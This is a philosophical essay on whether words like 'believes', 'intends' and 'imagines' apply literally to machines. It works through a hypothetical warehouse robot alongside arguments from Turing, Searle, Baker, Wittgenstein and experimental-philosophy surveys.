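# Can words such as "believes", "intends" and "imagines" be literally true of machines?

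## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine believes

A mental predicate is an expression used to describe a subject's mind, such as "believes that it is raining" or "intends to leave". People routinely apply mental predicates to one another, and they have applied them to computers for about as long as computers have existed. Philosophers disagree about what the words mean when applied to computers. Some hold that a machine could believe something in exactly the same sense as a person does. Others take such talk to be metaphor or a technical use of familiar words, and a few hold that it is meaningless. This dispute about words overlaps with the question of whether any existing machine is conscious, but a person can have a firm opinion on one and none on the other.

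Many of the disputed predicates report propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, intending or hoping. In English, we describe these states with a clause that gives their content. In "Ana believes that the shop is shut", the attitude is belief and the content is that the shop is shut.

Ordinary talk about gadgets is full of such reports. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives examples: my phone thinks we're in the car park, my watch doesn't realise we're on daylight saving time, the mail server won't talk to the network. He regards them as harmless shorthand for processes whose details the speaker neither knows nor cares about, and his evidence is that nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. The observation is good, but it shows only that speakers don't draw some of the inferences they would draw about a person, while they still draw others.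 Someone who hears that the phone thinks we're in the car park will expect the dot on its map to be there, and will distrust its directions.

### Four readings

A use of a word is literal when the word carries its established meaning and the speaker means the sentence to be true as it stands. A word is univocal across several cases when it has the same meaning in each. A word can be used literally in several cases without being univocal across them. For example, "the athlete is running" and "the engine is running" are both literal, but "running" means something different in each.

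The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in *1. The Problem*, a blog post about her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, classifies the ways to interpret scientists' statements that fruit flies decide or that neurons have preferences. Her classification also applies to machines, and for the phone it gives the following interpretations.

- On the nonsense view, "the phone thinks we're in the car park" says nothing true or false. Its denial is no better off, so a holder of this view cannot correct the speaker by replying that the phone does *not* think so.
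- On the metaphor view the sentence is figurative. Taken literally it is false, and its denial is therefore literally true.
- On the technical view the sentence is literal and may well be true, but "thinks" has a new and narrower sense in it. Computer "memory" is the obvious precedent: a laptop really does have sixteen gigabytes of it, and no one concludes that the laptop can recall last summer.
- According to literalism, such a sentence can be true in the sense that "thinks" has when the subject is the driver. "Can be" matters here. A literalist about the word may still deny that any phone has ever thought anything.

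A review of Figdor's *Pieces of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* attributes the nonsense view to Max Bennett and Peter Hacker, who were criticising talk about brains rather than machines. Figdor is a literalist who says that a mental verb refers to the same capacity in humans and non-humans, which distinguishes her position from the technical view. In a later post, *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she describes two forms of the technical view. In one, the word refers only to behaviour when applied to a non-human. In the other, it refers to a weaker relative of the human capacity, somewhere on a spectrum with the full human capacity at one end.

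Recent writing about AI uses more than one of these readings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on leading theories of belief and desire, language agents (systems that keep their working representations in English sentences) can have both. *AI and World Models* (2026) says that people used "mental metaphors" for computers long before language models, and that it is false to assume a language model has mental states like a person's. These two claims are separate, because a user who sincerely thinks the model has such states is speaking literally and, if the paper is right, is mistaken.

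What Shanahan calls "shorthand" can be classed as figurative or technical, so it isn't a fifth reading. When a speaker says her phone "thinks" she is somewhere, the use is figurative if, when questioned, she would replace "thinks" with a description of the location software. It is technical if she would insist that this is simply what "thinks" means for phones. Most speakers have probably never been asked, and there may be no fact about which they meant.

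### The warehouse robot

Phones are a poor test case because what we say about them matters so little. We will test the accounts that follow on a slightly more complex machine, which is imaginary but made of ordinary engineered parts.

A wheeled robot carries bins from storage shelves to a packing station. Its computer stores a map of the warehouse as a network of junctions joined by aisles. The map records each aisle's length, its status ("open" or "blocked") and the time of the last change. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. When the scanner detects a surface across the full width of aisle 7 for two seconds, the program sets that aisle's status to "blocked". The status stays "blocked" after the scanner no longer faces the aisle. If a later scan finds the aisle clear, the program sets the status back to "open".

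Because of the entry, the route planner leaves out aisle 7, as it does any aisle with the status "blocked". The robot transmits the change as a short code to the other robots, whose planners then leave out aisle 7 as well. The robot's own planner computes the shortest remaining route, which runs through aisle 9, and stores it as the current route. This route controls the motors until the robot arrives or a change on the map triggers a new calculation. Until then, the program does not compare routes again, and it fits other things around the stored route, such as when it reserves a charging point.

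Before the motors start, the program simulates the route. It runs the robot's own steering code on a model of the robot's width, load and braking distance, and predicts a series of positions and scanner readings. The program keeps these results in a separate part of memory, so no status on the map changes. If the simulation had predicted contact with a shelf, the planner would have discarded the route and tried the next shortest. It predicts no contact, so the robot sets off.

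The robot's engineers say that it believes the aisle is blocked, intends to go around by aisle 9, and imagined the detour before it left. The robot does not hold conversations. It sends status codes and logs its map changes and routes, but has no other description of how it works. It is not alive, and nobody at the firm thinks it feels anything.

From here on, "registers", "selects" and "simulates" are shorthand for these steps. A reader who suspects that the verbs presuppose a mind can go back to the steps.

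Now suppose that the surface across aisle 7 was a loose sheet of plastic film, which the robot could have pushed through. The engineers will say that the robot *wrongly* believes the aisle is blocked. The content of the reported belief, that the aisle is blocked, is false. But the engineers' report, that the robot believes this, may still be true, just as it is true that many people once believed the Sun went round the Earth.

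### Meaning, truth and evidence

We can ask what the engineers' report means, whether it is true, and what would show that it is true. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, separate these questions for a similar case. Researchers who test language models commonly say, for example, that a model is 75 per cent confident of something. Keeling and Street argue that such statements are literal. They consider it plausible but unproven that the models have degrees of confidence at all. They also think the methods researchers use to measure this confidence may be so unreliable that the statements are generally false even if the confidence exists.

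Keeling and Street's case for the literal reading starts from the fact that researchers support these statements with measurements, which would be odd if there were nothing to measure. They then argue against two non-literal readings. The first is that "the model is 75 per cent confident" only states the probability the model assigns to the next word. But researchers ascribe confidence in claims such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which is not a claim about which word follows which. The second is that researchers only want useful numbers from the system, whatever lies behind them. But the same researchers say they want *honest* models, and worry that a model might give well-calibrated numbers merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own that the numbers could fail to match.

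This is persuasive about what the researchers mean to say. It cannot rule out the nonsense view, since a person can intend to state a fact and fail to state one. It also doesn't quite settle whether "confident" means the same thing when applied to people and to models, although Keeling and Street do find researchers comparing models to students who give the same exam answer with different degrees of certainty.

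One way to gather evidence about a model's confidence is to ask it the same thing a hundred times and treat 95 identical answers as 95 per cent confidence. But the spread of answers depends on temperature, a user-chosen setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which the system draws its words. If two one-word answers have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises the more likely answer to about 84 per cent without changing the model. Keeling and Street think a temperature of 1 can be defended as the undistorted setting, but they find no account of why a model's confidence, if it has any, should show up in the spread of its answers.

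The evidence about the robot is easy to get, but the meaning of "believes" is hard to settle. An engineer who holds the technical view can define "believes aisle 7 is blocked" as "has a map entry for aisle 7 with the status 'blocked' that steers the planner", read the robot's memory, and be certain that the report is true. Her colleague, a literalist, might think the word means the same for robots as for people and doubt that one map entry is enough. A third engineer could share the literalist's view of the meaning and have no opinion about this robot. The question of meaning is therefore separate from the questions of truth and evidence, except for someone who holds the nonsense view, since a meaningless report leaves nothing to ask about either.

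Researchers who study how people talk to chatbots already distinguish between a user attributing a mental state to an AI and the AI having that state. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), a user's "do you understand me?" counts as attributing understanding to the AI, and scorers are told to judge only the language.

### Turing's prediction and an early reply

The argument about words is as old as the electronic computer. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson compared computers with brains in a lecture that the *British Medical Journal* printed in 1949 as *The mind of mechanical man*. One sentence of it, which Mays, in *Can Machines Think?*, quoted three years later, is a complaint about usage: "When we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language." (Valves were the glass tubes that did the switching in early computers.)

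Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, rejected defining "machine" and "think" by common usage, because an opinion poll would then be the way to find out whether machines can think, which he thought absurd. He instead described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing's replacement question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) did survey opinion, asking participants which of 40 mental capacities they attribute to language models. Their answers show what they think the models have, but don't establish what the words mean or whether the participants are right.

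Turing then made two predictions, one about performance and one about speech, which readers often conflate. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected the use of words and educated opinion to change. By the end of the century, he thought, people could say that machines think "without expecting to be contradicted".

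Sandis and Harper (2017), in *We don't want AI that can understand us*, read this as a forecast about what people would mean by "thinking", and hold that it came true because the use of the word loosened. It could come true that way, which would suit the technical view. But Turing mentions opinion as well as the use of words, and opinion can change while a word keeps its meaning. In 1500 most people would have denied that the Earth moves. Hardly anyone does now, and "moves" need not have acquired a new sense. Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's, described Turing's paper as propaganda more than philosophy, which fits the hope of changing minds at least as well as a forecast about word use. People may also stop objecting because they no longer take the sentence seriously, as nobody objects to the remark about the phone. Sandis and Harper's evidence, that people now casually attribute thought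 to the most basic machines, fits this explanation just as well.

So in this prediction Turing does not claim that machines would in fact think, or say whether "thinks" would mean the same thing for machines as for people. He even grants that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He sets this possibility aside because the difference could only make a machine fail his game unfairly, and would not matter if a machine succeeded.

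In a 1952 article in *Philosophy*, Mays insists that the question is about present usage. He says there would be no problem at all if it were about English in the year 2000. He finds that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines a machine by contrast with a being that has life, consciousness and will. He concludes that we balk at "machines can think" because we have already defined machines as things that do not think.

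This is a weak argument about mental predicates. If a machine is by definition something without thought, "machines think" is a contradiction, and contradictions are false, not meaningless. The definition also concerns only the word "machine", not the meaning of "thinks". If we call the warehouse robot an artefact instead, we can still ask whether it thinks. Mays partly concedes this when he suggests replacing "machine" with a neutral word such as "artifice", and says that something able to perform the human functions would no longer be what we now mean by a machine.

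Mays's better argument is that Turing's substitute changes the meaning of "thinking" until it has little in common with the ordinary one, and that behaviour is at best evidence for a mental state. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. Physicists could discover that middle C goes with a certain frequency only because people could already pick out the note by ear. In the same way, Mays argues, we must already know what "feeling pain" means before we can find out which behaviour goes with it. On this account, someone who defines "believes" by what the robot does confuses the evidence for a belief with the meaning of the word.

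Mays then gives an early statement of the nonsense view. He suggests that it would be meaningless to speak of a machine enjoying anything, because "enjoyment" has a meaning only by reference to private feelings. That is at least plausible for enjoyment. He extends the claim to thinking, arguing that human thought is always mixed with feeling and will, but this does not show that the word "thinks" requires such a mixture, and it shows even less about "believes the aisle is blocked".

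## Which mental words imply consciousness

Mental words may differ in how much they have to do with consciousness. If they do, the warehouse robot could have beliefs even if Mays is right about enjoyment.

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences that feel some way to the one who has them. Kind (2026), in *Qualia*, gives the examples of stubbing a toe and sipping freshly brewed coffee. A predicate is consciousness-implying if its truth is supposed to require a conscious subject. That description covers three different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

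### Three claims and a test for each

The strongest claim is that every instance of the state is conscious. We can test it with a sentence about a dreamless sleeper. "Ana is in a dreamless sleep, and she believes that Paris is in France" makes sense, and is probably true if Ana went to school, so believing doesn't have to be conscious every time. "Ana is in a dreamless sleep, and she is savouring her coffee" contradicts itself, which suggests that savouring is always conscious.

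A more modest claim is that the subject must be capable of consciousness, even if the particular state is not conscious. Ana's case doesn't test this claim, because she will wake up and so is capable of consciousness. A better test is the sentence "This machine could never have an experience of any kind, and it believes that Paris is in France." If only a possible subject of experience can believe things, this sentence is a contradiction. Some people hear it that way, while others hear a description of an unusual machine.

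The weakest claim is that hearers presume something is conscious when they are told that it believes or intends, since nearly everything they have heard described this way was conscious. A speaker can cancel this presumption without taking back what she said, as in "The robot believes that aisle 7 is blocked, though of course it isn't conscious of anything."

The cancelling test shows that consciousness was merely presumed only if the first half of the sentence is still literal after the second half denies consciousness. "My laptop hates me, though of course it isn't conscious of anything" also sounds fine, but nobody took the first half literally to begin with. People who hold the metaphor view deny that the first half is literal in the other cases too.

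Many people seem to accept that even pain can go unfelt, though philosophers usually treat it as conscious whenever it occurs. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter describes a 2020 study that he and Justin Sytsma ran, in which participants read about injured soldiers who deny feeling any pain until the battle is over. Asked to choose, 70.2 per cent said that during the battle such a soldier "has pain but does not feel it", and the rest said that he has no pain. Later studies suggest that the answers depend on context and that "pain" may have more than one sense. Still, if most people accept unfelt pain, it would be surprising if their word "believes" required a feeling.

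### Believing

Ana's belief about Paris is a standing belief, which she has had since school and keeps while she sleeps or thinks about something else. It becomes an occurrent belief whenever she judges that Paris is in France. Occurrent beliefs may well usually be conscious. But most of a person's beliefs at any time are standing, and the robot's map entry resembles a standing belief in at least one way, since the status stays "blocked" after the scanner has turned elsewhere.

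It is harder to say whether a believer must be *capable* of consciousness. The philosopher John Searle argued in the early 1990s that an unconscious state is a mental state only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness. Ana's belief meets this condition, since she could wake up and think it. On his view, a machine that could never think anything consciously would have no beliefs, and reports of its beliefs would be "as-if" talk.

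Searle starts from the fact that people believe things under one aspect and not another. Someone can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H2O, although water is H2O. Searle holds that facts about neurons and behaviour never settle which of these a person believes, and that a belief consists only of neurons while it is unconscious. He concludes that an unconscious belief can have an aspect only because the neurons could produce a conscious thought with that aspect.

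One objection is that the way a state is used can settle the aspect under which it represents something. A person who believes that the glass contains water, and who knows no chemistry, will drink from it when thirsty but look blank when asked whether it contains hydrogen. Similarly, the robot's map identifies aisle 7 by the junctions at either end, not as the aisle where the plastic film is hanging. We can tell this from what the program does. If someone tells the robot that the film has come down, the aisle's status won't change, because nothing in the program connects the film with that entry.

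Searle would reply that behaviour always fits more than one interpretation. That may be true, but he then needs to explain how consciousness narrows the interpretations any further. The experience of thinking "that's water" doesn't obviously contain anything that rules out the interpretation "that's H2O".

Searle's theory could be true of beliefs without being part of what the word "believes" means. Chemists before the 1780s took water to be an element. They were wrong about water but used the word correctly. In the same way, someone who says that an unconscious machine believes something could be wrong about what beliefs are while using "believes" correctly. If Searle is right, her sentence is false, but it doesn't follow that it is contradictory, let alone meaningless.

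### Intending

Intentions needn't be conscious at every moment either, since "Ana is in a dreamless sleep, and she intends to hand in her notice on Monday" is as acceptable as the sentence about Paris. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues for a different requirement, that forming intentions takes an irreducible first-person perspective. Baker concludes that machines are not agents, because they lack this perspective and an agent must be able to form intentions.

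Baker regards the premise about agents as a matter of definition. For the premise about intentions, she borrows an account from the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda, in which intending something means being disposed to think and endorse a thought such as "I shall do A". The word "I" is essential to that thought, and Baker uses a story to argue that no name or description can replace it.

Believing that J. Johnson is wealthy is different from believing that one is wealthy oneself, even for J. Johnson, because he can have either belief without the other. For example, kidnappers knock J. Johnson, a multimillionaire, on the head, and he forgets his earlier life. He barely earns a living on a sheep farm and reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire. He now believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the state lottery, around the time the newspaper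 reports that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not.

Baker gives two main reasons for thinking that machines lack this perspective. One is that nobody could program it. A program applies rules to items of information, and no rule takes a person from facts about someone to the realisation "that's me". Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was the killer. Her other reason is that a computer could make a kind of mistake about itself that a person can't. When Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be wrong about the heartburn (it could be a mild heart attack), but she can't be wrong about whose it is. A computer could correctly answer third-person questions about itself and a second computer, yet answer every first-person question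 as if it were the second computer. Baker concludes that a computer uses "I" as just another name.

She concludes that machines cannot lie, promise or even assert anything. In a note she adds that words for actions, such as "solving a problem", don't literally apply to machines, which puts her close to the metaphor view.

This argument is about *self*-consciousness, which Baker defines without reference to feeling. For the sake of argument, she allows machines to have thoughts, in the sense of internal states with propositional content. She counts a being as self-conscious if it can have such states with irreducibly first-person content. If all her premises are true, "intends" requires a subject that can think of itself as itself, but a further argument is needed to show that the subject must also have experiences.

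Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, replies to her by rejecting the premise that intending requires a first-person perspective. He first strengthens her case. To show that computers can't act, she must claim that machines *necessarily* lack the first-person perspective, not just that they lack it so far. He accepts the premise that agents form intentions. He also doesn't claim that robots are self-conscious, and thinks it would be daft at this point for a roboticist to say that there is something it is like to be their robot.

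He replaces Castañeda's account with one from Donald Davidson. On Davidson's account, Ana does one thing with the intention of doing another if she favours doing the second, believes that she will do it by doing the first, and acts because of these attitudes. The attitudes must also cause the action "in the right way", to exclude luck. Suppose a man who wants to go to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. A hijacker then diverts it to England. The man's attitudes got him onto the plane and he ends up where he wanted to be, but he didn't get there in the way he intended.

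Davidson's account includes a belief about what the agent herself will do, and Baker could say that this belief needs the first person, even though the account doesn't mention "I". Berkich answers that the agent only has to believe it *of* the thing that is in fact the agent, which takes self-representation but not self-consciousness. He adds that a caveman escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose valuable time if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" first.

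The caveman isn't much of a problem for Baker, because on Castañeda's account intending is a disposition, and she says the agent need never put the intention into words. The other answer requires too little of the agent. Suppose the amnesiac Johnson reads that J. Johnson will escape arrest if he telephones the police by noon. He wishes this man well and believes of him that he will escape arrest by telephoning. But Johnson doesn't reach for the telephone, because he doesn't realize that he is the man.

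A better reply comes from her own later work, which Berkich also describes. She distinguishes a robust first-person perspective, which includes a concept of oneself, from a rudimentary one, which infants and dogs have. A dog wants its bone, the bone is over there, so it digs over there. It can do this without thinking about itself, because the only digging it can start is its own.

An ordinary machine can have part of this. Suppose the warehouse robots broadcast their battery levels by robot number, and ours is number 12. To act on the message that number 12 is low, it needs a record of its own number, and if that record is wrongly set to 21, it will go to the charger when a different robot is low. The sensor on its own battery sends it to the charger without using a number, so a wrong record can't cause that mistake. Information about a robot that happens to be this one therefore works differently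 from information that directly controls this one. Baker denies that machines have any such difference, and compares them to self-defrosting refrigerators. The computer that answers as if it were its neighbour misuses the word "I", as a beginner in English can. None of this gives the robot a concept of itself, but it suggests that the simplest intentions don't need one.

Berkich also attacks the claim that machines *necessarily* lack a first-person perspective. He thinks it treats machines like wind-up toy cars, in which notches on a plastic disk fix the route. Real robots also get information from sensors and from trial and error, and some programs come from other programs or from mutation and selection. So a machine isn't limited to what its programmer put in. That weakens her argument for impossibility, though it doesn't explain how to build a first-person perspective, and he doesn't claim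 it does. As an example of what machines can do without one, he gives the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity*, which mapped the ground and chose their own routes to places mission control had selected. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and grants that someone still has to show that a machine can have the underlying attitudes.

If Davidson's account is roughly right, "intends" implies consciousness only to the extent that "believes" and "is in favour of" do.

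### Imagining

People use "imagine" for at least three activities. They imagine a purple square by calling up something like a picture of it. They imagine that the shop is shut so they can work out what they would do. And before pulling a tin from the bottom of a stack, they imagine what will happen.

Of these mental words, only "picturing" implies experience. "Ana is in a dreamless sleep, and she is picturing a purple square" is a contradiction, because picturing a square while asleep is dreaming. Some psychologists posit unconscious imagery to explain how people perform on visual tasks, but a person who had experienced no image could reasonably object to their calling this "picturing".

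Supposing also fails the sleeper test, but this doesn't show that supposing requires consciousness. "Ana is in a dreamless sleep, and she is multiplying 17 by 24" sounds just as wrong, yet pocket calculators multiply without experiencing anything. A word that passes the test can apply to an unconscious state, but since sleep stops deliberate thinking as well as experience, a word may fail without implying consciousness.

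Simulation is the activity closest to what the robot does when it tries out the detour before setting off, and saying that a machine incapable of experience did this is not contradictory. Human imagining of this kind does not always involve mental images either. People with aphantasia report having none, yet many can still work out whether a sofa will go round the bend in the stairs. The engineers' remark that the robot imagined the detour therefore need not mean that it had mental images, though a visitor who overhears the remark may well suppose that it did.

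### Where speakers draw the line

The test sentences so far have relied on the reader's own sense of what sounds right. Researchers have also asked groups of people which mental words they would apply to things that seem to have no experiences.

In a 2008 study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, participants rated sentences about an invented company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged 2.8. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 5.3, while "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" averaged 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to companies.

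Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated part of this with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The average score was 6.5 for "intends to release a new product this January", 5.8 for "believes that its profit margin will soon increase", and 1.6 for "is now vividly imagining a purple square". The last sentence is clearly about picturing something, especially with the word "vividly", so we can't infer from its low score how people would react to "Acme is imagining what its rivals will do".

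The ratings are fairly secure, but their explanation is disputed. Sytsma and Machery also gave 22 people sentences about behaviour. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" averaged 6.2, while "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. People know that companies can't eat. They also know that companies can't smile or laugh, and they may reject "experiencing great joy" for that reason, without thinking about consciousness.

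The wording is also flawed, because the sentence about the court's ruling says what Acme is upset about and "is feeling upset" doesn't. According to Reuter, Adam Arico tested the two differences separately and found that the word "feeling" made no difference, but saying what the company was upset about made a substantial one. Reuter also reports a study by Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols in which people who replaced the company's name with a pronoun tended to choose a plural one. If "Acme believes" is short for "the people at Acme believe", it describes human beings and has little bearing on machines.

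This difficulty doesn't arise for a robot, because it has no staff. In Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, Knobe describes an experiment in which Bryce Huebner told people about a robot that acted exactly like a human being. People were willing to say that the robot "believes that triangles have three sides" but not that it "feels happy when it gets what it wants". This result is directly relevant to the warehouse robot, although Huebner's robot could do far more.

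Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, challenged the idea that people sort mental states by consciousness at all. They described a simple robot called Jimmy that either picked out a coloured box or avoided a stimulus that would hurt a person. Reuter reports average ratings on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). People without philosophical training averaged 5.15 for the statement that Jimmy saw red and 2.54 for the statement that he felt pain. Philosophically trained participants averaged 3.48 for seeing red. Philosophers count both seeing red and feeling pain as conscious experiences, so untrained people who shared their concept should have treated the two alike.

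*Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma 2018) takes up the usual reply, that "see red" can also mean just telling red things from others by sight. When Sytsma and a colleague instead asked "Did Jimmy experience red?", the average answer did not differ significantly. This is a good answer to the objection only if ordinary speakers use "experience" as philosophers do, and Reuter reports evidence from collections of everyday English that they don't.

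Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that people said the robot Jimmy "saw" the colour because the question gave them no other way to report what he did. They offered a list of statements to tick, including one that Jimmy "detected" green, and only 7 of 25 people ticked "Jimmy saw green". But Sytsma points out in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that only 16 of 28 people ticked "saw green" when the story was about Timmy, a normal undergraduate. Timmy can obviously see, so the format probably put people off ticking that statement.

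Sytsma then ran four versions, with 90, 100, 85 and 127 participants divided between Jimmy and Timmy. With nearly the original list, 42 per cent ticked that Jimmy saw the colour. Slightly more than half ticked the statement when it became "Jimmy saw the blue box", and a clear majority did when "detected" was removed from the list. The share depends a good deal on the other words available, as his critics would expect. But a majority chose "saw" even when "detected" was on the list, so the lack of that alternative can't be the whole explanation. In *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Peressini (2014), who tested people's understanding of experiences and of the beings that have them, warns that experiments with artificial subjects such as robots have their own limits.

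Chatbots complicate such experiments because many people aren't sure that chatbots lack experiences. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents about ChatGPT. About two thirds gave it at least some possibility of having subjective experiences, though this could include people who thought it very unlikely. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who used such tools more often were readier to attribute some consciousness to them, and that the researchers cautioned that non-experts may not have the experts' concept in mind. If a user who thinks ChatGPT might be conscious says that it believes something, her remark can't show whether "believes" implies consciousness. Acme Corporation was a better test case because hardly anyone thinks a company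 feels things.

People distinguish between attributing experience, such as emotions and consciousness, and attributing intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also treats the two as distinct.

### A verdict on each word

Saying that someone believes something doesn't imply that the belief is conscious. Hearers often presume that the believer is conscious, but speakers can apparently cancel that presumption, and Huebner's participants attributed belief, but not happiness, to a robot. Nothing so far shows that the meaning of "believes" requires the believer to be capable of consciousness. Searle's theory might still be true of beliefs. If it is, the engineers' report about aisle 7 is false, but not because they misused a word.

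"Intends" is similar, but it also requires that what the subject represents can guide its own conduct, and not just describe an individual that happens to be itself. The robot's stored route meets this requirement because it controls the robot's own motors. But an intention to become less vain also requires a concept of oneself, so Baker's argument still applies there.

"Imagines" implies consciousness when it means picturing, because every instance of picturing is conscious. In that case, the engineers could say it of their robot only as a figure of speech or in a new sense. The word can also mean supposing or simulating, which doesn't imply consciousness. Because the picturing sense is so familiar, the engineers would do well to say which one they mean.

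## The argument that mental words belong to human discourse

A person could accept that beliefs needn't be conscious and still refuse to say that the warehouse robot has any. She might think that "believes" and "intends" get their meaning from how people use them with one another, and that applying them to a machine separates them from that use. Her argument has four premises.

1. A mental predicate means what it does because of its role in human discourse.
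2. That role includes sincere avowal (telling others what one thinks or feels), giving reasons, holding people responsible and responding to them with sympathy.
3. Applying the predicate to a machine engages none of this.
4. A word removed from the role that fixes its meaning does not keep that meaning.

She concludes that "the robot believes that aisle 7 is blocked" is senseless, figurative, or about something other than belief. If the argument works, it rules out literalism, but it doesn't establish which of the nonsense, metaphor and technical views is correct.

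### Where the premises come from

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, since none of the writers discussed here states all four premises. Tiuninas (2025), in *The Hard Problems of AI*, comes closest to stating the first. He holds that we have no good grounds for treating the word "conscious" as more than a move in a language-game, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for an activity that consists partly of using words. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, make the weaker claim that the behaviour that entitles us to apply a mental predicate *partly* constitutes its meaning.

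The second premise draws on several sources. The point about avowal comes from Bennett and Hacker, who argue that people learn to say "it hurts" and "I want" as partial substitutes for their natural behaviour, and add "I think that" to speech they already have. The point about sympathy comes from Long (2010), who notes in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* that if a person is in pain or afraid, those around her may owe her understanding and help. Long also reports the philosopher Oswald Hanfling's view that a robot able to give reasons for what it does and says would be doing something very like genuine speech. I have found nobody who says that responsibility helps to fix the meaning of "believes".

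Bennett and Hacker count responsibility for one's actions among the marks of a person. That is a different claim, so including responsibility in the list is a reconstruction.

The third premise is also stronger than its sources support. Long thinks that when roboticists write of a robot's "emotions" in quotation marks, the word still carries some, though not all, of the implications it has for human beings.

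For the fourth premise, *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) describes a principle that critics of neuropsychology have relied on: if a word gets its meaning from descriptions of whole persons, nobody can use it in that sense to describe parts of human bodies. Applying the principle to machines is a further step, which Long comes close to taking with an example from Wittgenstein. The time of day at a place depends on where the sun stands in that place's sky. The sun isn't in its own sky, so we can't make sense of "it's five o'clock on the sun" just by understanding "it's five o'clock here", though it may seem to mean that it is the same time there. Long thinks that mental words may fail in a similar way when we extend them to robots.

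### Wittgenstein's remarks

Supporters of the argument can appeal to several short remarks by Wittgenstein, which differ in scope and strictness. Three are from a part of *Philosophical Investigations* that he had completed by 1945. His editors list two of these, 284 and 360, among the passages whose English they changed significantly for the second edition, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single word of the translation.

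In remark 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that we can say only of a living human being and what "resembles (behaves like)" one that it has sensations, sees, is blind, hears, is deaf, or is conscious or unconscious. His list doesn't include believing or intending. He is replying to someone who suspects he thinks there is no pain without pain-behaviour.

In remark 284, which is also about sensation, Wittgenstein asks us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and says that one might as well ascribe them to a number. He then turns to a wriggling fly, where pain "seems able to get a foothold". A fly doesn't avow sensations or give reasons, so this remark fits badly with the idea that mental words apply only where they keep their whole role in human discourse.

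In remark 360, he responds to the exclamation that a machine surely can't think. He replies that this isn't an empirical statement, and that we say only of a human being and what is like one that it thinks. But he adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of ghosts. Elsewhere he calls talk of a doll's pain a secondary use of the word, one that depends on the ordinary use. A child who says her doll is in pain is not talking nonsense, but different things follow than if she said it of a person. Long's example is that we should pretend to give the doll aspirin, but not really do so.

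The remark closest to the nonsense view comes earlier, in the *Blue Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated to students in 1933 and 1934. He says that if someone had asked a century before whether a machine could liquefy a gas, the difficulty would have been that no such machine existed yet. The difficulty with "a machine thinks" is that the sentence "seems somehow nonsensical", as if we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. The phrase "seems somehow" is cautious, and Wittgenstein is describing how a philosophical puzzle arises, in a discussion full of warnings about misleading analogies. The comparison also fits the warehouse robot poorly, because the engineers know exactly what to look for to find out whether their robot believes that aisle 7 is blocked, whereas nobody can say what to look for to find out the colour of the number 3.

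### Criteria, and behaving like a human being

A criterion, in Wittgenstein's sense, is evidence that counts because of what a word means, while a symptom counts because experience has shown that it goes with the criterion. His example is angina, then a name for a throat disease. If doctors define angina by the presence of a certain bacillus, finding the bacillus in a patient's blood is a criterion, and an inflamed throat is a symptom. He adds that doctors often use the name of a disease without ever deciding which evidence is a criterion and which is a symptom.

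Bennett and Hacker hold that certain kinds of behaviour are criteria for mental predicates. They say it is no coincidence that people in agony shriek. They distinguish the pain from the shriek, since someone can be in pain and hide it. Their rule is that we can sensibly ascribe a mental attribute to something only if we can sensibly describe it as behaving in a way that exhibits the attribute. A chair can't behave thoughtfully, so "the chair is thinking" makes no sense.

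Hanfling, whom Long quotes at length, thinks that what counts as behaving depends on how closely a machine's behaviour resembles a human being's, for example in engaging our sympathies. He imagines Edward, an artificial person who has held a steady job among us for years and one day reveals what he is. Hanfling thinks we would not take back everything we had said about Edward's feelings, and that someone who kept denying them would be like a philosopher who doubts that other people have minds.

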